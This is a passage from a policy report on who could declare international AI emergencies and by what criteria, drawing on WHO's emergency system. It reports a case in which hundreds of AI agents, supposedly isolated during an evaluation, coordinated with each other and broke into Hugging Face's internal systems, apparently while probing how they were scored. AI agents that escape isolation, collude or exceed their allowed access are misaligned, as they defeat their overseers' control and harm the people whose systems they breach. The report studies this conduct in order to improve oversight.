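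Legal definitions are also hard to apply quickly to single events. The EU's AI Act, for example, counts an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident. An engineer can't decide overnight whether that has happened, though a court could within a year. The PHEIC definition is vague too, but it is applied by senior experts who can call on lawyers and WHO staff. Companies would need measurable substitutes for the legal terms before an incident began.

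### Standing conditions

The fourth pattern is applying rules written for distinct events to harms with no clear start or end. The main example is ChatGPT's possible effect on mental health. OpenAI's estimate of 500,000 people was about 0.07% of weekly users, and it does not show that the chatbot made them ill, since some would have been ill anyway. Anthropic found a severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations with Claude.

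A lasting harm from AI products used worldwide would meet any test of international spread from the day someone discovers it. An emergency body would then have to either keep a declaration in force permanently, which would make it meaningless, or never issue one, which would hide any worsening of the harm. Polio's twelve years as a declared emergency illustrate the first problem.

Gomez and colleagues recommend following the example of banks, which expect some fraud every day and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. If regulators allowed the share of ChatGPT users at risk to rise by a fifth, the threshold would be 0.084%, or about 100,000 more people a week if the number of users stayed the same. But if the number of users doubled and the share did not change, 500,000 more people would be at risk without triggering the alarm. Regulators would therefore need to limit the total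 as well as the rate. They would also have to agree on what to count, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things. Each company currently decides for itself how much harm is normal.

In mid-May 2026, around the time Tedros declared the Ebola emergency, a commission convened by WHO's Europe office made a similar request, calling on WHO to declare climate change a PHEIC. Arete News' *WHO-backed commission urges climate emergency declaration* (2026) reports that the commission argued that worsening climate impacts pose a systemic threat to health, security and economic stability.

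The commission has a fair case on two parts of the definition, since climate change is serious and no country can deal with it alone. But climate change is not sudden, and "international spread of disease" describes only some of its effects, such as mosquitoes carrying infections into new areas. A declaration would also be very hard to end, and renewing temporary recommendations every three months makes little sense for a problem that will last for generations.

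WHO can issue standing recommendations on long-term dangers without declaring an emergency, and it could still declare one over a particular outbreak caused by a flood or heatwave. Supporters of declaring long-term dangers emergencies could reply that WHO has kept polio under a declaration for years and that the label would bring attention, but that attention might last only a few weeks. For AI too, lasting harms probably belong with regulators who publish limits and long-term advice, and an emergency body should step in only when one of those harms suddenly gets worse.

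### The attack on Hugging Face, date by date

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems over the weekend of 11–13 July 2026. Gomez and colleagues wrote before the attack, so the classifications below are this report's own exercise, based on what the public knew on each date.

| Date | What the public knew | Three-part test | Eight criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Nothing | Nobody outside could apply it | Nobody outside could apply them |
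| 16 July | Autonomous agents had reached some internal data and credentials; nobody had identified the model behind them | Arguably met | Alert, or escalate on a strict reading |
| 20 July | Much the same, with more press coverage | Arguably met | Same as 16 July |
| 26 August | The agents were OpenAI's, and about 700 of them had taken part | Weaker, because the need for a joint response had faded | At least an alert; escalate if July's loss of control still counts |

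The 16 July entry comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had told the police and had found no tampering with public models or datasets, but it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. The event was extraordinary because the agents had run the whole attack themselves. Other countries were at risk because nobody knew who was responsible or whether the agents had other targets. For the same reason, nobody could be sure that one government could deal with it alone.

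A strict reading of the eight criteria depends on the trigger for loss of control. The developer was unknown, so nobody had confirmed that anyone could shut the agents down. But a human attacker might have been directing them, and an assessor who assumed so would have moved on to the other criteria. The harm that Hugging Face described seems well below level 4, and the closest of the ten earlier cases, the espionage campaign of September 2025, fell outside the 90-day window. That leaves the near-miss criterion, which results in an alert because tampering with models that people around the world download could have been severe and the same kind of attack could hit other companies.

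Four days later, on 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) relayed Hugging Face's account, but the public still knew little more. OpenAI found that same day that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). An assessor with OpenAI's information could have escalated at once. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of gap "detection asymmetry". They argue that it justifies mandatory reporting, because the company that sees the danger first has the least incentive to report it.

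On 26 August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…*. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the evaluation was scored. This was much stronger evidence of an extraordinary event than there had been in July, but OpenAI had long since acted to contain the agents, so there was less for governments to do together. The case for declaring an emergency was probably strongest in July, even though the least was known then.

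The result in August also depends on whether the trigger covers the whole event or only the developer's control in August, which Gomez and colleagues leave open. The trigger refers to a developer that lacks control, in the present tense. OpenAI plainly lacked control for part of July, but it may have regained it by August.

Chatham House argues that the way an incident is framed determines whether people see it as an isolated failure or as a larger threat that calls for an exceptional response. Hugging Face accurately described the attack as a security breach, so the police and security specialists were the natural people to call. If OpenAI had announced it first, as a loss of control over hundreds of agents, governments might have treated it quite differently.

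### What an alert could have added

WHO's reviewers rejected a middle level of alarm partly because nobody could say what it would make governments do. An international alert on 16 July could have included specific requests, such as for every large AI developer to check within a day whether its own agents were responsible. That check might have led OpenAI to the answer before 20 July.

It could also have asked AI companies to help the investigators. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a freely available model, on its own computers. That worked, but a smaller victim might not have had the computers to do this.

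Some warnings already cross borders without a new institution. On 21 July, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team, relayed news of the hack in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). An official alert would mainly have added questions for the companies and a deadline for answering them. With no legal duty to reply, OpenAI could have ignored the questions. Once its role was known, governments could also have used the alert as an excuse not to escalate.

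Some jurisdictions have begun to set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. China's guidelines for generative AI sort incidents into four levels of severity. An international alert could build on these reports, though a company might have to describe the same attack in several ways.

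### What capability thresholds could contribute

The safety policies of AI companies already tie safeguards to capability thresholds, defined levels of dangerous ability. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in which a model approaching a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can stop its further development or release. Such thresholds give a warning before anyone is hurt. They would also make the triggers easier to apply, since the theft of a model matters far more if tests have shown that it can help someone build a weapon.

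Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that developers publish quite different thresholds and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Disagreement over where a threshold lies can also block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. They suggest that governments prepare responses that would be useful in many scenarios rather than wait for agreement. In their small pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies they tried. However, they had rated only 13 of 65 possible government capabilities, and they treat the ranking as tentative.

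A threshold also describes what a model can do, whereas an emergency is something that has happened or is about to happen. Once one company's model crosses a threshold, its successors and its competitors' models will probably cross it too, and the existence of such models becomes another standing condition. The first crossing might justify an international alert. After that, thresholds would be more useful for deciding how seriously to take a theft, a loss of control or an attack like the one in July.

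## Who could declare an AI emergency, and with what authority

Criteria for an AI emergency are of little use until somebody has the job of applying them. In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

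Convening governments falls short of declaring an emergency, because they would still have to decide whether they faced one. The leaders also named no thresholds and created no agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The options for who could declare an AI emergency range from a new treaty body to no one at all.

### A new treaty body

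Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the statement. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Stubb would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Støre made the same comparison in News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA is a better model for verification than for raising alarms. Governments must notify it of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, but its head cannot declare an international emergency as the WHO Director-General can.

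*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fuller structure, in which governments would adopt a treaty of shared aims and then add protocols on particular problems. A protocol on safety could create a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a way of settling disputes. An emergency power would fit easily into this structure. The head of the agency could declare an emergency on the commission's advice, and the council could end the declaration.

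In principle, this improves on WHO's arrangement, because scientists would assess the danger and government representatives would weigh the costs. Heath mainly criticized WHO for leaving both jobs to medical experts. A treaty could also require governments to make their companies report incidents.

The difficulty is getting governments to sign. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose starting with a core group and aiming for universal membership later. They also argue that governments will more readily commit to sharing the wealth AI might create before anyone has gained any of it. This argument may apply less well to emergency declarations, because the United States and China can guess that the first one would probably concern one of their own companies.

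Officials can draft a treaty before it has political support. Chatham House gives the example of an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate, which American officials had drafted years before governments agreed on it in Kigali in 2016. Governments can also agree on treaties quickly after a disaster. Five months after Chernobyl, they adopted a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents. But waiting for a disaster to prompt a treaty is little help to anyone who wants an alarm in place before the first AI disaster.

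### Existing bodies with agreed protocols

WHO could already declare an emergency over a disease designed with AI, because the International Health Regulations cover illness from any source. Chatham House suggested the Financial Stability Board and the UN's digital office for other kinds of crisis. All three bodies have staff, contacts and a mandate, so they would need only an agreed protocol for AI. In the 2008 financial crisis, governments worked mostly through existing central banks and finance ministries, and Chatham House partly credits this for the speed of the response.

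In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues judged that existing institutions could meet some of the demands of biological and cyber emergencies but were much less ready for a loss of control over an AI system, which is where this approach would probably fail. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated were indispensable, so a gap in any one of them could defeat the response. They rated each capability at most twice, so these results are only suggestive.

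An authority to declare emergencies may therefore be most needed for those that no existing body covers. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locked files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House says the attack led to very little international reform because no institution had jurisdiction over it.

A protocol would therefore have to name a default body for events that no other body clearly covers. The UN Secretary-General is one candidate. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets him bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. This is close to a power to declare an emergency, and he can use it without asking a committee. But the threshold is high, and the United States and China have vetoes in the Council.

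### A coalition or regional declarer

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting at which nine governments, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, signed a declaration on AI safety, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits its signatories to work on early warning systems and recognises the value of classifying incidents in the same way. The signatories also agree to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

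The companies' signatures may matter more than the number of governments. A coalition without the United States would normally learn late about an emergency at an American company, but OpenAI or Anthropic could notify this coalition directly. Chesterman and Hall argue that the main problem in governing AI is between governments and private companies, not between East and West, and that waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis". Africa CDC has shown that a regional body can declare an emergency on its own authority.

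There are good reasons to doubt that the Paris Call's signatories could raise a credible alarm. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. An alarm from the signatories about a Chinese model would look like an accusation from rivals. Poorer countries may also resent such an alarm, because advanced economies wrote most of the new financial rules after 2008 and Sierra Leone is the only low-income country among the nine governments in Paris.

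### Channels between governments and no declarer

In separate statements after the September summit, Washington and Beijing both promised a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, a phrase ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from each. A government that fears travel bans or similar penalties takes less risk by giving a confidential warning than by raising a public alarm. A private warning also avoids telling criminals about a weakness that engineers have not yet fixed. And either government can use the channel before the two agree on what counts as an emergency.

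However, such a warning reaches only one government. If a fault in an American model were harming patients in Kenya, neither the United States nor China would have to tell the Kenyan government. Outsiders also cannot check what the two countries have agreed. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. Before the November talks, Bessent still described the incident channel as one of their aims (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*), although the two governments had announced it in September.

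Governments could have both a confidential channel for exchanging information and a person or body that declares AI emergencies. WHO's procedure starts with confidential exchanges and becomes public only if the danger seems serious enough.

### Present law, and the case against brakes

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Reuters on 9 October that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The Act binds companies, including foreign ones that sell in Europe, and regulators can fine those that break it. WHO has no comparable power. Virkkunen has also argued that foreign companies take account of EU rules, so Europe helps to set standards elsewhere (Cakirtekin, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*, 2026).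 On this view, an official who could only declare an emergency would add little to regulators who can already enforce rules.

But in September she had said that global rules were necessary because the duty to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model does not apply worldwide, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. The two statements are compatible if she meant that the Act is sufficient for Europe, but other continents still get no warning under it. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the 13 October letter asking for an international oversight body.

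President Trump rejects international control of AI, saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. His ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said that Washington would not let others regulate American companies so heavily that they could not stay ahead of China.

Supporters of a body that could declare AI emergencies can point out that a declaration orders nobody to do anything, but WHO's declarations have led governments to close their borders against its advice. Ministers wanting political cover might similarly ban American AI products after a declaration, which could benefit Chinese companies. Supporters have a stronger argument that governments may impose bans after any frightening news, and that an official body could at least advise against needless ones. Trump said in November that "we have to watch it", and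 he has agreed to the channel with China. He might tolerate an alarm that only shared information, though he would probably suspect it was the first step towards regulation.

The table compares the answers.

| Answer | What would bind states | How it would get companies' evidence | Position of the US and China | Time to a first alarm | Who ends the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty body | A treaty, for those that join | Reports that the treaty requires | Could stay out | Days, once the body exists | A council of governments |
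| Existing bodies | Their present mandates | Whatever members pass on | Members of most, with vetoes in the Security Council | Days, and longer if no body is responsible | Each body in its own field |
| Coalition | A political promise | Directly from companies that sign | Outside | Hours to days | The coalition |
| Channels only | The agreement between the two governments | Whatever each government knows | They run the system | Hours, but in private | Nobody, since nobody declares one |
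| Present law | National or EU law | Reports that the law requires | Their companies must comply where they sell | Days | Regulators |

### What carries over from WHO

WHO's opt-out rule would not work for AI, which has no founding treaty. But only the duty to report needs legal force, and national laws could provide it. The national emergency powers that Chatham House recommends could include demanding data quickly or temporarily restricting a service. A country could make an international declaration one of the conditions for using these powers. Courts and parliaments should be able to review their use, since a declaration would then have immediate commercial consequences, as WHO's 2009 pandemic declaration did when it triggered vaccine contracts.

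WHO may act on reports from journalists and doctors when a government stays silent. This approach would only partly work for AI, because few outsiders can see inside an AI company the way a doctor can see a patient. Employees are the closest equivalent to those doctors, and the governments that signed the Paris Declaration promised secure channels through which employees and others could report systemic risks without retaliation. Chatham House also suggests that outsiders monitor how AI systems behave through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch trading before they inspect a firm's books. Such monitoring would not have revealed what OpenAI's agents were doing inside an evaluation.

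WHO's rule of consulting the affected country without giving it a veto would also suit a body that declares AI emergencies. That body would usually consult the country where the developer is based, because only its government can compel the company to act. But it would have much less leverage over the United States or China than WHO has over most governments. If it embarrassed the United States, it might lose access to evidence from American companies. A short, fixed consultation period would limit the opportunity for pressure but could not remove the fear of offending a superpower.

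Experts with industry ties were a problem for WHO in 2009, and they would be a bigger problem for an AI emergency committee, because AI companies employ many of the people who understand the newest models. The obvious alternative is the staff of national AI safety institutes, some of which have testing agreements with leading developers. They are government employees, so the committee would depend less on companies and more on ministers, as the COVID-19 committee did. A reasonable rule would exclude anyone paid by an AI developer or owning its shares, and let company engineers give evidence without a vote. Chesterman and Hall add that scientists should not have to settle political questions alone.

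WHO committees have taken between an afternoon and several weeks to agree to a declaration. A body for AI would have to act within hours, and even that would be too slow for some harms, so developers need to be able to stop their own systems. Companies that signed the Paris Declaration promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, but these cannot stop copies that other people have downloaded. Early advice can still help. During WannaCry, some British hospital trusts shut down their own computers as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name.

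**Recommendations.** WHO addresses its recommendations to governments, but an AI body would also have to address companies, so WHO's practice is only a partial model. Besides asking developers whether their agents were responsible, the body could ask them to keep their records and withdraw a faulty update. It could ask governments to pass on warnings and avoid blanket bans. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions helped in most scenarios but was decisive in only 4% of them. Containing a system already in use was decisive in 32%, more than any other capability they rated. If these results hold up, a declaration that only coordinates institutions would often help but would rarely be enough on its own.

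WHO has no test for ending an emergency. An AI body should avoid this gap by deciding how declarations end before it makes any.

### A minimal design

Much of this could work without a treaty. A small office inside an existing body could serve the governments and companies that signed up, and could use the channel between Washington and Beijing if both governments allowed it. The time periods below are illustrative.

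1. When the office receives a credible report, it can issue a notice the same day, with questions that companies have 24 hours to answer.
2. Its head can declare an emergency after consulting the developer's home government for at most 12 hours.
3. The declaration lapses after 72 hours unless the committee has met and at least a third of its members support it.
4. It then lasts 30 days. Each renewal needs a majority, and after three renewals the matter passes to regulators as a standing condition.
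5. After each meeting, the office publishes how many members took each side and why.

WHO's history suggests that a declaration should stand if one-third of the committee supports it. In January 2020 half the committee wanted to declare an emergency over COVID-19, and in July 2022 six of 15 members wanted one over mpox. If the Director-General had declared both emergencies before the committee voted, a majority rule would have cancelled them. A one-third rule would have kept both, but would have cancelled a declaration over mpox in June 2022, when only three of 14 members were in favour.

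The Hugging Face attack shows how the timetable might work. If the head had declared an emergency on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the committee would have had until 19 July to decide whether to confirm it. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, so the committee would have had to decide without knowing this. A confirmed emergency would have ended on 18 August, eight days before METR published its investigation.

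#### Declaring first

One official acting on a few hours' evidence could damage an innocent company, and a committee that met afterwards might just endorse the decision. If a declaration lapses unless the committee confirms it, members who doubt the evidence only have to withhold their support, whereas WHO's Ebola committee in May 2026 would have had to ask for a withdrawal. An unconfirmed declaration would also end quickly, which reduces the harm of a mistake. In the model used earlier for WHO, cutting the harm of a false alarm from 6 units to 2 would lower the threshold for declaring from 23% to 9%.

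The head might instead refuse to declare an emergency, perhaps under pressure from the developer's government. Letting a third of the committee call a meeting and publish its view would not force a declaration, but would make a refusal harder to hide.

#### Publishing disagreement

A company that dislikes a recommendation could quote the members who opposed the declaration. Members might also soften their views, knowing that employers or ministers would read them. Publishing the arguments and how many members took each side, without names, as WHO did for mpox in July 2022, protects members reasonably well, although in a small field colleagues may guess who said what. Companies would probably find a dissenting expert to quote anyway, and if the committee's reasons were public, other people could judge whether the dissent was sound.

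#### More than one level

The main objection to a middle level at WHO was that it would have no clear purpose. Here the two levels have different purposes. A notice is a request to companies for answers, and an emergency declaration is a request to governments to act together. Some notices could also be automatic, for example after the theft of a dangerous model, which would leave less to bargain over. Bank regulators already do something similar. According to Chatham House, a bank whose score for importance to the financial system passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

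A government could still press the office to stop at a notice, and the office might give in. But if a company left the notice's questions unanswered for 24 hours, the head of the office would have a reason to consider the higher level without having to prove harm.

#### Automatic expiry

Some dangers, such as a stolen model, last much longer than 120 days. A company might also delay its answers in the hope that the emergency would lapse first. The committee can renew a declaration while urgent work remains, and can treat a company's delay as a reason to renew. Once that work is finished, regulators and police are better placed to manage the long-term danger of a stolen model. If thieves then used the model in an attack, the head could declare a new emergency the same day.
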